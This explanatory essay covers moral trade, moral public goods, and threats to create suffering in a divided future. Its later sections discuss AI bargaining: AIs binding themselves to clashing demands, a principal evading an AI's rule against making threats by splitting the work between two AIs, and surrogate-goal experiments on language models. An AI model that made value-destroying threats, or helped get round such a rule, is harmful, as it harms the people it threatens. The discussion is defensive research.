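A hybrid good is a use of resources that scores highly on two or more moral views. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a hedonist and a lover of freedom who control one galaxy each. Acting alone, the hedonist would create a society of perfect bliss and the other would create one of perfect freedom. If the hedonist can add a lot of freedom while giving up little pleasure, and the freedom-lover can do the reverse, each can get more of what they want across the two galaxies.

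Even a perfect hybrid in both halves can only double a linear party's value, because a party with half the resources already has half of the best possible value. Forethought calculates that each party would only about double its value even if it achieved 99.999 per cent of what was possible in both galaxies. To multiply value by 100, 100 equal parties would need one use of resources that was nearly ideal on all 100 views, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. Trades among many holders can work differently if they all value some of the same things. The totalist in the example started with 4,900 and could never have more than 9,800, so the deal for 9,480, which multiplies its score by 1.93, leaves little more to gain.

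The twofold limit applies to equal shares. A party that starts with a fraction *x* of the resources can multiply its value by at most 1/*x*, so a small party could gain far more. Suppose the totalist has one of the 100 galaxies and the suffering-focused party has 99. Without a trade, there are 2 units of suffering and the totalist scores 98. If a trade lets the totalist run 99 galaxies strictly, it scores 7,918, about 81 times as much, and suffering falls to 1.98. Both parties would be better off, though the suffering-focused party would gain very little and would surely ask for a better deal.

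In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects most trades between two linear views to yield much less than the limit. Each view's ideal use of matter is likely to be very specific, so a compromise may score badly on both. If the parties have equal shares, a hybrid beats letting each party do as it likes only if it achieves more than half of the maximum on both views. For example, two totalists who disagree about which experience is best would do better to use their shares separately if a mind designed for both experiences is worth only a tenth of the maximum to each of them.

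Forethought calls a related problem the "narcissism of small differences". Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob probably each have more to gain by trading with Claudia than with each other, because neither can worship both gods at once. Pelc makes a similar point about "pet issues". A vegetarian who doesn't care about software and an open-source advocate who doesn't care about diet can easily do each other a favour.

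The totalist and the strict suffering-focused party have the same advantage, because galaxies are nearly worthless to the suffering-focused party and suffering is a by-product that the totalist doesn't want. A careful galaxy keeps about 97 per cent of the standard galaxy's value to the totalist while removing nine-tenths of the suffering. The limit on gains from resources doesn't restrict how far suffering can fall, because the suffering-focused party isn't trying to produce anything. Total suffering falls to a fifth of its original level if that party cedes everything in exchange for the careful design, and to about an eightieth in the most favourable strict deal. Forethought's doubts about linear views therefore apply mainly to parties that want to fill the same galaxies with different things.

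Forethought expects that a minority who care about digital minds could trade for large improvements in those minds' welfare if most people don't care much and the improvements take few resources. The trade would be harder if suffering were part of what the other party valued. Someone who thinks that a good life has to include painful struggle would want much more in return for removing it.

### Would people agree to moral trades?

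Pelc tested people's willingness to make moral trades in two survey experiments before the 2024 US presidential election. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 for a political cause and met someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. They could agree that both would give the money to a charity instead. Pelc randomly assigned the topic. The deal was accepted by 86 per cent of participants when the donations were for Democratic and Republican causes, and by 73 per cent when they were for pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

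The most common specific objection was that Taylor might not keep the bargain, which 27 per cent chose for the party-political deal and 23 per cent for the abortion deal. Moral objections were more common for the abortion deal. Twelve per cent said it would betray their beliefs, compared with 4 per cent for the party-political deal, and 17 per cent said people should not make deals about political or moral beliefs, compared with 14 per cent.

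Pelc also told some participants that members of Congress trade votes to get their bills passed. Pelc expected this to make the deal seem more normal, but it made people less willing to accept the deal. The effect was stronger among those who tended to judge acts by rules and disappeared among those who judged them by results.

The second experiment took place in the last days of the campaign, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans. The alternative was public park conservation, which Pelc chose because few people were likely to feel strongly about it. Even so, 83 per cent accepted the deal, including 88 per cent of moderate partisans and 78 per cent of strong ones. Pelc had expected people to be keener on a deal with a strongly committed opponent, since it would stop a more determined person from donating, but the opponent's commitment made almost no difference.

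Pelc's own model helps to explain these results. If *D* and *R* are the Democrat's and the Republican's party donations in dollars, the Democrat's utility is

*γ*(*D* − *R*) + *α*(200 − *D* − *R*),

where *γ* is the strength of the Democrat's commitment and *α* is the value of a dollar for the parks. If both give $100 to their parties, the Democrat's utility is zero. If both give to the parks, it is 200*α*, however strong the Democrat's commitment. But a Democrat who cheats gets 100*γ* + 100*α*, which is more than 200*α* whenever *γ* is greater than *α*. In this model, strong commitment doesn't make an honest deal less valuable. It makes cheating more tempting. The opponent's commitment doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the model gives no direct reason to prefer a more committed opponent.

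These surveys probably overstate how willing people would be to trade when a lot is at stake. The $100 was imaginary, and accepting the deal only meant that two opposing donations would not take place, whereas a suffering-focused party in the galaxy example has to help a totalist fill more galaxies. Real attempts have also had trouble getting started. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match opposing donations to the US parties and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord attributes this to unresolved questions about election law, while Pelc says that the Federal Election Commission eventually approved the plan but the founder lacked the money to run it.

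It is also unclear whether trading makes opponents more tolerant of each other. In the 2025 draft, people who had just completed an imaginary trade were slightly more tolerant of the other party, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the abstract of the later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc writes more optimistically that the evidence suggests moral trade may foster political tolerance.

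Research on sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for material benefits however large, gives stronger reasons for caution. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, studied 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in question, but some were absolutists who would reject them no matter how much their people gained. Absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

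The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the first version offered settlers peace in return for giving up 99 per cent of the West Bank. In the second, the United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the payment, Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

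The payment made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The researchers found the same pattern among the Palestinian groups. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side instead cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students roughly in half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. The sacrifice didn't seem to raise people's confidence that anyone would carry out the deal, so greater confidence in its success apparently doesn't explain these drops.

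A 2025 review, *What Sustains Wars*, warns that attempts to buy off committed believers could backfire. But sacred values do not rule out every deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals. Both groups preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular combined practical benefits, such as freedom of movement and access to holy sites for everyone, with recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The study measured each population's overall preferences, so a minority of absolutists could still have fiercely opposed any of the 55 deals.

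A trade about galaxies could provoke the same anger if it looked like buying permission to make people suffer. Tomasik's version is less offensive because the suffering-focused party gives up material resources and gets what it considers sacred. That party's supporters would still have to accept a contract that allowed 20 units of suffering, and some might call this a betrayal even though the alternative was 100.

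Both sides might find the deal easier to accept if they saw it as an exchange of moral sacrifices. The totalist gives up some of the happiness in every galaxy, and the suffering-focused party gives up the certainty that nobody will suffer in its own galaxies. Tomasik notes that people are more willing to give up a sacred value for another sacred value than for money. Ord suggests a virtual currency that people could spend only on moral services, partly to avoid the discomfort of trading sacred things for ordinary ones.

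## Pooling shares for aims that many people hold weakly

A trade between two equal holders with linear preferences can at most double what each gets from a share. The gains can be far larger when many holders each care a lot about a private project and a little about a shared aim. Such an aim is a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that poverty relief benefited him equally whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give if they knew that everyone else would.

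The name comes from Paul Christiano's *Moral public goods*, which describes a kingdom of a thousand rich nobles and a million poor peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about their own. Giving a dollar to a peasant is therefore worth only one cent to the noble who gives it, so nobody gives. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble and gives it to the peasants, each noble loses one dollar, but the peasants' total gain is worth ten dollars to them. The nobles would all vote for an income tax of up to 90 per cent.

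### A million galaxies

Forethought applies the same reasoning to space. In its hypothetical example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can spend it on a private project that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves, or on something that everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own project a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so all of them choose their own projects. If they all funded the shared good instead, each would give up one galaxy of their own project and get a million galaxies of the shared good. Everyone would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

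To see when pooling pays, let *N* be the number of equal holders and *m* the value of a galaxy of the shared good, where a galaxy of one's own project is worth 1. A holder who gets *x* galaxies of the private project, in a universe with *g* galaxies of the shared good, has a utility of *x* + *mg*. Separate spending gives everyone 1 and full pooling gives everyone *mN*, so pooling pays if

*N* > 1/*m*.

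With *m* at a thousandth, any group of more than a thousand holders can gain by pooling, even if nobody else joins.

The same algebra also applies to unequal shares, which Forethought's example doesn't include. A holder with a fraction *f* of the pooled resources gains only if *m* is greater than *f*. Someone who owned a hundredth of all the galaxies would refuse to join, so an auction that concentrated ownership could leave the pool without its largest contributors.

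The example assumes that all holders value the same shared good, that nobody cares about anyone else's private project, that pooling costs nothing, and that preferences are linear. In support of linearity, Forethought points out that, under some standard technical conditions, a separable population view must be linear in the number of people at a given level of welfare.

A fuller version adds ordinary needs such as food and shelter, and gives each person a utility of √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*, where *x* is the person's spending on basic needs, *y* is their spending on private projects and *g* is total spending on the shared good. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

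| Who decides | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on a private project adds 0.025 to its owner's utility. When 10 billion people each put a dollar into the shared good, each of them gains 0.05, so they abandon their private projects completely. If there were fewer than five billion people, they would put nothing into it. Forethought thinks real people might value private projects thousands or millions, and possibly billions, of times as much as shared ones. It concludes that power should be widely distributed, provided people have some way to act together.

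### The temptation to keep a galaxy

Each holder does best by keeping their own galaxy while everyone else contributes. If *k* other people have joined the pool, a holder gets *m*(*k* + 1) by joining and 1 + *mk* by staying out. Staying out is better by 1 − *m*, whatever *k* is. If 999,999 people have already contributed, the last holder gets about 1,001 by keeping their galaxy and 1,000 by giving it up. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and each holder ends up with 1.

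Free-riders can't be excluded, because a person can be glad that a happy civilisation exists without contributing to it. Lighthouses differ in that harbour fees may once have paid for them, since ships had to come into port and could be charged there.

### Taxes, norms and contracts

Forethought considers taxation the best remedy available, and Christiano also regards coercion as essential. A tax requires a government with enough reach to collect it, so Forethought warns against a future of millions of independent territories. It suggests elsewhere that a nightwatchman might collect taxes in distant settlements.

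Goldstein and Salib (2026) give a reason in *Liberalism Forever* to expect democracies to spend on public goods. A dictator can stay in power by rewarding a few supporters, but a leader who needs the votes of half the electorate can't afford to buy off each voter, and does better by funding things that benefit them all. For a moral public good, this works only if voters care enough about it to reward the leader. Taxes would also fall on people who don't value what they pay for, and a minority's favourite cause may get nothing.

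Social norms don't require a government. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in a small community, but Forethought expects it to stop working beyond hundreds or thousands of people. In the galaxy example, pooling only becomes worthwhile at about that size. Norms can also form around arbitrary goals, and are hard to renegotiate if they are too demanding.

Voluntary contracts would be fairer, since people who don't value the good could stay out. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it much cheaper to detect fraud, monitor compliance and make binding commitments, which would help people reach the efficient bargains that Coase described. Forethought had similar hopes at first but found free-riding surprisingly hard to escape. Even when contracts are cheap, each holder has a reason not to sign, because they still benefit if the others do.

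An assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others also sign, removes the risk of paying alone. If it requires everyone's signature, one person can block it by refusing. If it requires 90 per cent, each person has a reason to sign only if their signature might decide whether the contract takes effect. Forethought models a case in which 1,000 people value the shared good 1 per cent as much as their own projects and decide simultaneously whether to pledge a dollar. The contract succeeds about a third of the time, even though success would give each signatory nine dollars' worth of benefit.

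In the same model, the million galaxy owners would succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Ten thousand owners would succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time, though success would make each signatory nine times better off. The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

Paying signatories a small bonus if the contract fails would help only slightly, because people stay out in the hope that the contract will succeed without them. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that voluntary participation can work when a public good is all-or-nothing, but that full participation is not an equilibrium when people can provide a little more or less of it. A fund for happy civilisations would be adjustable in this way, since it can always fill one galaxy fewer.

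Forethought also raises the possibility that a holder who expects someone to organise a contract could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would use their own shares to provide the good that this holder used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign the contract. The organiser could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared about the good, but holders might try to change themselves before the organiser made that promise.

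Evidential cooperation in large worlds is a proposal for escaping free-riding without contact between the parties. A vast universe probably contains many agents who reason much as a given holder does, so the holder's decision to fund the shared good or keep the galaxy would be evidence that they do the same with theirs. Even a single ruler of Earth would then have a reason to contribute. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates choices partly by what they indicate about the world, supports this reasoning. So do functional decision theory and some versions of causal decision theory, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). Standard causal decision theory does not, because it considers only what a choice brings about, and the holder's choice has no effect on these agents. The gain also depends on having many correlated agents who share the holder's public aims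 but not the private ones. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that people's decisions may correlate mainly with those of agents who share their values, which would leave much less to gain.

### When pooling changes little

The thousandfold gain depends on how people respond when a good becomes cheaper. Someone might spend 5 per cent of their resources on shared aims whether each dollar brings in one dollar or ten billion. Forethought thinks this fits how people give today, since they rarely donate much more of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they had believed. If all million owners behaved this way, the shared good would get 5 per cent of the galaxies with or without an agreement.

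Diminishing returns make it risky to divide resources without a way to pool them. Suppose 100 people have one unit of resources each and a utility of √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* is private spending and *g* is total spending on a shared good. Acting separately, they put about 0.01 per cent of all resources into the shared good. A single ruler with all 100 units and the same preferences would put in about 1 per cent, because extra private spending adds less to the utility of someone who already has so much. If the 100 people coordinate, they put in half.

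Even when people coordinate, dividing resources among many of them can reduce shared spending. Suppose each person wants one unit for private use, places no value on more, and values each unit of the shared good a hundredth as much as that private unit. A ruler with 100 units would keep one and spend 99 on the shared good. Fifty people with two units each would keep 50 in total and spend the other 50 on the shared good.

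People may also prefer a smaller pool. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values benefits to the nation at 0.01 per unit and the universal good at 0.0001. Pooling with a billion compatriots raises the first value to 10 million, while pooling with all 10 billion people raises the second to only one million, so the nationalist pools with compatriots. Totalists who disagree about which experiences are best could split into separate pools for the same reason.

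One reader of Christiano's essay doubted that most people want to end global poverty for its own sake, reasoning that people who did would try harder to coordinate. The reader later acknowledged overlooking the World Bank and the international target for aid. Weak efforts could also result from free-riding, so they don't show whether people lack a shared aim or fail to act on it.

### Happy civilisations as the shared good

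Forethought doesn't analyze pooling among people with rival population ethics. Its model can be extended to that case, but the extension here is inference and the numbers are invented. A pure totalist would fill a galaxy with happy people without any agreement. Pooling matters more for people who would like happy strangers to exist but would rather spend their own galaxy on something else.

Suppose 600,000 of the million owners are weak totalists of this kind, who value a galaxy of happy strangers a thousandth as much as their private project. Another 200,000 have a person-affecting view and give the galaxy no value. The remaining 200,000 are suffering-focused. Because a few inhabitants will be miserable, they count the galaxy as a loss equal to one ten-thousandth of their private project's value. Nobody's private project involves any suffering.

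| Arrangement | Weak totalist | Person-affecting holder | Suffering-focused holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends separately | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak totalists pool their galaxies | 600 | 1 | −59 |
| Everyone must contribute | 1,000 | 0 | −100 |

The tax makes the majority a thousand times better off, so a leader who needed only their votes would have good reason to propose it. The person-affecting holders would lose their projects and get nothing they value in return. The suffering-focused holders would be worse off even under the voluntary pool, which lets them keep their own galaxies, because it turns a weak preference for happy strangers into 600,000 crowded galaxies that would also contain suffering.

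This shared good has some public support, since participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues generally favoured adding happy people. But if their median ideal population of about a million applied to the whole universe, the pool would run out of useful things to fund almost immediately.

A fund could attract more contributors by choosing a design with less suffering relative to happiness. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* proposes using people's "normative goods-to-bads ratio", roughly how much happiness they require for each unit of suffering. In the earlier example of three galaxy designs, the standard design had 50 units of happiness per unit of suffering, the careful one 475 and the strict one 4,000. A fund that used the strict design could appeal to anyone whose required ratio was below 4,000. Each galaxy would have about 18 per cent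 less value for a totalist, so totalist contributors would gain from the change if it increased contributions by at least 23 per cent. People with the strictest suffering-focused views would still object, and people with person-affecting views would still have no reason to contribute.

### Preventing extreme suffering

Preventing extreme suffering is a better candidate for a good that nearly everyone values, for much the same reasons that most parties could accept a ban on torture. *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann, 2020) makes a related argument about present-day priorities. People who want a flourishing future and people who want to prevent suffering disagree about the value of avoiding extinction, but they share an interest in making the future better if civilisation survives. Extending that argument to a fund for divided galaxies is a further inference.

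The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a 2017 survey in which 14,866 people said what a future civilisation should strive for. "Minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim, and roughly a third ranked it highest. This moderately supports the idea of a shared aim. Pooling only requires people to give the aim some weight, even if they don't rank it first, but the ranking doesn't show how much of their own resources they would give up for it.

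A fund for this purpose might also need far less. Suppose that one in a hundred of the million galaxies would otherwise contain extreme suffering, and that preventing it takes one galaxy's worth of resources in each case. Each owner values preventing it in one galaxy a thousandth as much as their own project, so no owner would fund this alone. A levy of 1 per cent would fund all 10,000 cases. Each owner would lose 0.01 times the value of their own project and gain 10 times its value. They would keep 99 per cent of their resources for whatever they liked, including happy civilisations or empty space.

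Owners would still be tempted to avoid the levy, and they would have to agree on what counts as extreme suffering. The fund would also resolve only part of the dispute. Someone who is neutral about creating even miserable people would get nothing for their 1 per cent unless the fund also protected existing people. Someone with a strict suffering-focused view would welcome the fund but still object to the milder suffering in the galaxies that totalists populated using the remaining 99 per cent.

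## Threats to create suffering

If someone will give up resources to prevent suffering, other people have a reason to threaten to cause it. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he doesn't value. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas both parties to a moral trade would think the trade had made the world better.

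Alice's commitment is a value-destroying threat, meaning a commitment to make the world worse by another party's view unless that party gives something up. Forethought's *Better Futures* notes that she could also threaten to destroy something Bob values or to refuse to produce it. But threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives her more leverage while giving up no more herself.

### Planning more suffering to raise the price

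Few real cases would be as clear as Alice's, because a totalist's ordinary plans may also cause suffering. In an invented example, a totalist's mild plan for a settlement would cause 20 units of suffering. A clean plan would cause none, but would leave the totalist with one galaxy's worth less value. A suffering-focused party would give up a tenth of a galaxy to prevent each unit, so it would give up to two galaxies for the clean plan. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the totalist receives 1.5 galaxies.

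Before bargaining, the totalist could switch to a harsh plan that causes 100 units of suffering and is worth half a galaxy less to the totalist than the mild plan. The suffering-focused party would then trade up to ten galaxies for the clean plan, and would hand over 5.25 if the two split the gain evenly. The table compares the results in galaxies, with the totalist's gain measured from the mild plan without a deal.

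| Outcome | Suffering | Totalist's gain | Suffering-focused party's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild plan, no deal | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Totalist sells the mild plan | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Totalist sells the harsh plan | 0 | 4.25 | 5.25 |
| Harsh plan, no deal | 100 | −0.5 | 10 |

If *b* is the most the buyer would pay and *c* is what the clean plan would cost the seller, the price is (*b* + *c*)/2. Making the seller's original plan worse raises *b* and lowers *c*, so it raises the price whenever *b* rises by more than *c* falls. The totalist can do this without lying, by really adopting the harsh plan. An AI that used Nash's solution would then take that plan as the disagreement point and award the totalist the higher price.

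The essay *extortion and trade negotiations* tests for extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what would have happened without the threat. The threatener must do best if the target gives in, giving in must leave the target worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must leave both worse off than the default. If the mild plan is the default, selling the harsh plan meets all three conditions. The suffering-focused party loses 5.25 by paying, but would have lost only 2 if the totalist had not tried to sell anything.

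If the harsh plan is the default, though, the suffering-focused party has given up 5.25 to avoid a loss of 10, which looks like an ordinary bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since the parties are negotiating what one will give up so that the other doesn't carry out the threat. Telling them apart requires knowing what the totalist would have done if it had expected nothing in return, and the totalist can always say that it preferred the harsh plan all along.

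A totalist could even come to value the harsh plan for its own sake. Forethought mentions that groups might modify themselves to produce things that others regard as bad. The totalist's stated preference would then be sincere, and the suffering-focused party would still have to pay. Even without any scheming, holders with harsher plans will end up with more of the universe if they receive larger payments.

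### Why suffering-focused holders are the most exposed

The more weight a party gives to suffering, the more it will give up to prevent it. Suppose a threatener can fill one galaxy with as much suffering as the best galaxy has happiness, and would otherwise leave it empty. A totalist would give up at most one happy galaxy to stop this. A party that counts a unit of suffering as heavily as 100 units of happiness would give up to 100. A strict suffering-focused party would give up everything it had, unless it could prevent more suffering by using its galaxies in some other way.

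Such a party also has few ways to retaliate. It can't credibly threaten to create suffering, because it would consider that outcome worse, and it can't threaten to leave its galaxies empty when it already planned to. Forethought raises the worry that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A strict suffering-focused party that lost galaxies this way would also lose what it could have offered totalists in exchange for gentler designs.

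People with an asymmetric person-affecting view are also vulnerable to these threats, wherever the suffering would take place. Someone who cares only about what happens in the Milky Way has less to fear from threats to create suffering in other galaxies, but a threat against people already living in the Milky Way would affect almost everyone.

### What carried-out threats would cost

If both sides knew exactly how the other would respond, nobody would need to carry out a threat. The target would give in, or the threatener would see that threatening was pointless. Mistakes are more likely when parties commit themselves early. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each does so before it can check what the other has done, they will have made incompatible demands that neither can withdraw. They could instead promise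 to back down if their demands conflict, but each might fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that letting AIs read each other's code could make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive, though it could also help the AIs verify cooperative commitments.

Even a small number of carried-out threats could do enormous damage. Suppose they use 1 per cent of all resources to create the worst possible suffering, and everything else goes as well as it could. If a unit of bad counts as much as a unit of good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, compared with 1 if nobody had carried out a threat. If a unit of bad counts as much as 100 units of good, the total is 0.99 − 100 × 0.01 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. In general, if a unit of bad counts as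 much as *w* units of good, the future is worse than an empty universe once threats use more than 1/(1 + *w*) of all resources. This threshold is half of all resources for a totalist (*w* = 1), about 9 per cent when *w* is 10, and just under 1 per cent when *w* is 100.

Someone can have a high *w* without holding a suffering-focused view. Forethought points out that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any good that could make up for them. If a star's energy could produce 100 times as much suffering as happiness, a totalist would also judge the future in the example slightly worse than nothing.

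On views that limit how much value the universe can have, the result also depends on how they combine good and bad. The next table applies the earlier formulas for satiable views to a universe of 10²² star systems where carried-out threats have ruined 1 per cent of the systems. The verdicts are from Forethought, which assumes only that threats use a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

| Type of view | Value in the example | Is a mostly great future likely? |
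|---|---|---|
| Limited above, good and bad counted together, light weight on bad | Almost 1 | Yes |
| Limited above, good and bad counted together, heavy weight on bad | Below 0 | No |
| Limited above and below, counted separately | About 0 | No, at most zero net value |
| Limited above but not below, counted separately | About −10²⁰ | No, probably worse than nothing |
| Unlimited, light weight on bad | 98% of the maximum | Uncertain |
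| Unlimited, heavy weight on bad | −1% of the maximum | No |

Totalism is an unlimited view that gives bads a light weight. Forethought's verdict for such views is uncertain mainly because their holders must share the universe with others who also want as much of it as possible. The 98 per cent in the table doesn't account for this, since it is based on the assumption that everyone else does what a totalist would like. Most suffering-focused views give bads a heavy weight. Many ordinary people probably have views with an upper limit, but it is hard to guess which of the first four rows those views belong in.

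Since most of these views are sensitive to threats, Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that means giving up a lot. This conclusion depends on threats using a meaningful share of resources, and nobody knows how to forecast that share. Forethought says it has not studied the subject closely and that very little has been written about it publicly. Learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to publish, and most of the proposed defences have had little public scrutiny.

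### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is a firm policy of never giving in to threats. If the totalist in the example knew that the suffering-focused party would refuse, it would gain nothing from the harsh plan and would lose half a galaxy by carrying it out.

But the policy has to be extremely reliable. The totalist gains 4.25 galaxies if the other side pays and loses 0.5 if it refuses, so the harsh plan is worth trying whenever the chance of payment is above about 11 per cent. A party that mainly wants to reduce suffering will struggle to convince anyone that it would allow 100 units of suffering that it could prevent for 5.25 galaxies. It also needs to distinguish extortion from trade, because if it refused every payment, it would miss the good deal for the mild plan.

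Threateners may also punish people for precommitting not to give in. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, argues that such a precommitment makes threateners worse off, so they may want to deter people from making one by harming what those people really care about. As Baumann acknowledges, this is a reason for caution but does not show that refusal would fail.

### Laws against threats

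If the law banned such threats, each party would not have to resist them alone. Existing law often treats a threat of violence as a crime, and may release people from contracts signed under duress. However, Forethought observes that the threshold for prohibiting a threat is usually high. For example, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her that he will otherwise be sad, even if this distresses her. No legal system has yet drawn the line in a way that excludes value-destroying threats, which suggests that it may be very hard to draw objectively.

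A court trying the totalist for extortion would have to decide whether the totalist would have chosen the harsh plan without hope of payment. The law could instead limit suffering itself, whatever the motive. If it allowed at most 20 units of suffering in each settlement, the totalist could no longer use the harsh plan as a threat, though it could still sell the mild one. The limit would matter even more to both sides, because it would set the most suffering that anyone could threaten in one settlement.

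Forethought doubts that a legal system could reliably prevent threats to create suffering while also being stable and acceptable to everyone. Parties that expect to profit from threats might demand compensation for signing an agreement to ban them, which would be a kind of extortion. A party that later became much stronger might abandon the agreement. The ban would also need physical enforcement wherever people or AIs could create suffering.

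### AIs that refuse to make threats

Developers could instead build AIs that will not threaten anyone on behalf of the person or group they act for. If AIs do most of the bargaining and all of them follow this rule, threats would be much harder to make.

A principal could avoid the rule by telling one AI to prepare the harsh plan and another to sell the clean one, without mentioning any connection between them. And if only some AIs follow the rule, the others gain an advantage, so each principal has a reason to choose one that doesn't follow it.

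An AI that divides resources for everyone could close part of the first gap by refusing to reward inflated plans. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a bargain should start from what each party would have if none of them preyed on the others. The AI would then base the totalist's compensation on the mild plan, at 1.5 galaxies, and the totalist would gain nothing by preparing the harsh one. The AI would still have to work out which plan the totalist would have chosen, perhaps from evidence that predates any prospect of compensation. Gathering that evidence would be easier before people know how the division will work.

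### Surrogate goals

Another approach accepts that some threats will happen and tries to make them harmless. A party gives its AI an extra goal that the party does not care about, and hopes that threateners will target this goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann published it the following year under the name "surrogate goals".

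Baumann's example is a goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If a suffering-focused party's AI cared as much about preventing such spheres as about preventing suffering, a threatener could demand a galaxy and threaten to make spheres. The AI might still give up the galaxy. But if it refused and the threatener followed through by making spheres, nobody would suffer as a result.

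Surrogate goals therefore prevent the worst results of extortion, but not extortion itself. This makes a large difference in Forethought's arithmetic. If carried-out threats used 1 per cent of resources and surrogate goals deflected nine-tenths of them, only 0.1 per cent would go to creating suffering. With bads weighted 100 times as heavily as goods, the total value would be 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 instead of −0.01.

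For the surrogate goal to work, threateners have to believe that the AI really cares about it. The goal must not distort the AI's behaviour when nobody is making a threat, which is why Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs. It should also leave threats about as attractive as before. If advances in mining made platinum spheres very cheap, extortion would become more profitable. If the spheres were too expensive, threateners would go back to threatening suffering. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as a key obstacle, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models threateners who know better than their targets how hard each threat would be to carry out. A goal that leaves threats about as attractive to one threatener may then be too hard for another to target.

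Suffering-focused parties face a special difficulty because they share an original goal. Suppose ten of them would each give up one galaxy to prevent an episode of suffering. A threatener could demand up to ten galaxies by threatening to create that suffering, but only one by threatening to create one party's spheres. All ten would therefore need a common surrogate goal, but Baumann notes that each might prefer a rarer one that attracts fewer threats.

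Surrogate goals also would not remove suffering that is a by-product of something another party wants. In the earlier example, the totalist might agree to replace the 80 extra units of suffering in the harsh plan with a threat to make spheres, because it added them only to get a larger concession. The 20 units in the mild plan would remain, and the suffering-focused party would still have to accept them or offer something in return for removing them.

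In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by saying they will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the user leaves a market. The surrogate threat was to burn the $100 instead. They wanted the model to be as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as it originally was to the harmful one.

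Instructing the models to respond to surrogate threats as they would to the corresponding harmful threats worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better, and so did a method with three prompts. The first asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, the second asks for it to be rewritten as the corresponding harmful threat, and the third asks for a response to the rewritten version. The third prompt leaves out the fact that the original threat is harmless, so this can't affect the response.

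The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested the models in 1,216 other scenarios, without threats, where a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step method changed the chance that a model would intervene by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

These results show that developers can produce the desired responses in simple cases, at least in older models such as GPT-4. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious harmful counterpart. The experiments did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to target it, so they give little evidence about whether the goal would deflect threats in practice.

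### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a broader class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies players who delegate a game to representatives and can tell them to ignore some strategies or to value outcomes differently. These instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have, however the representatives would have played it.

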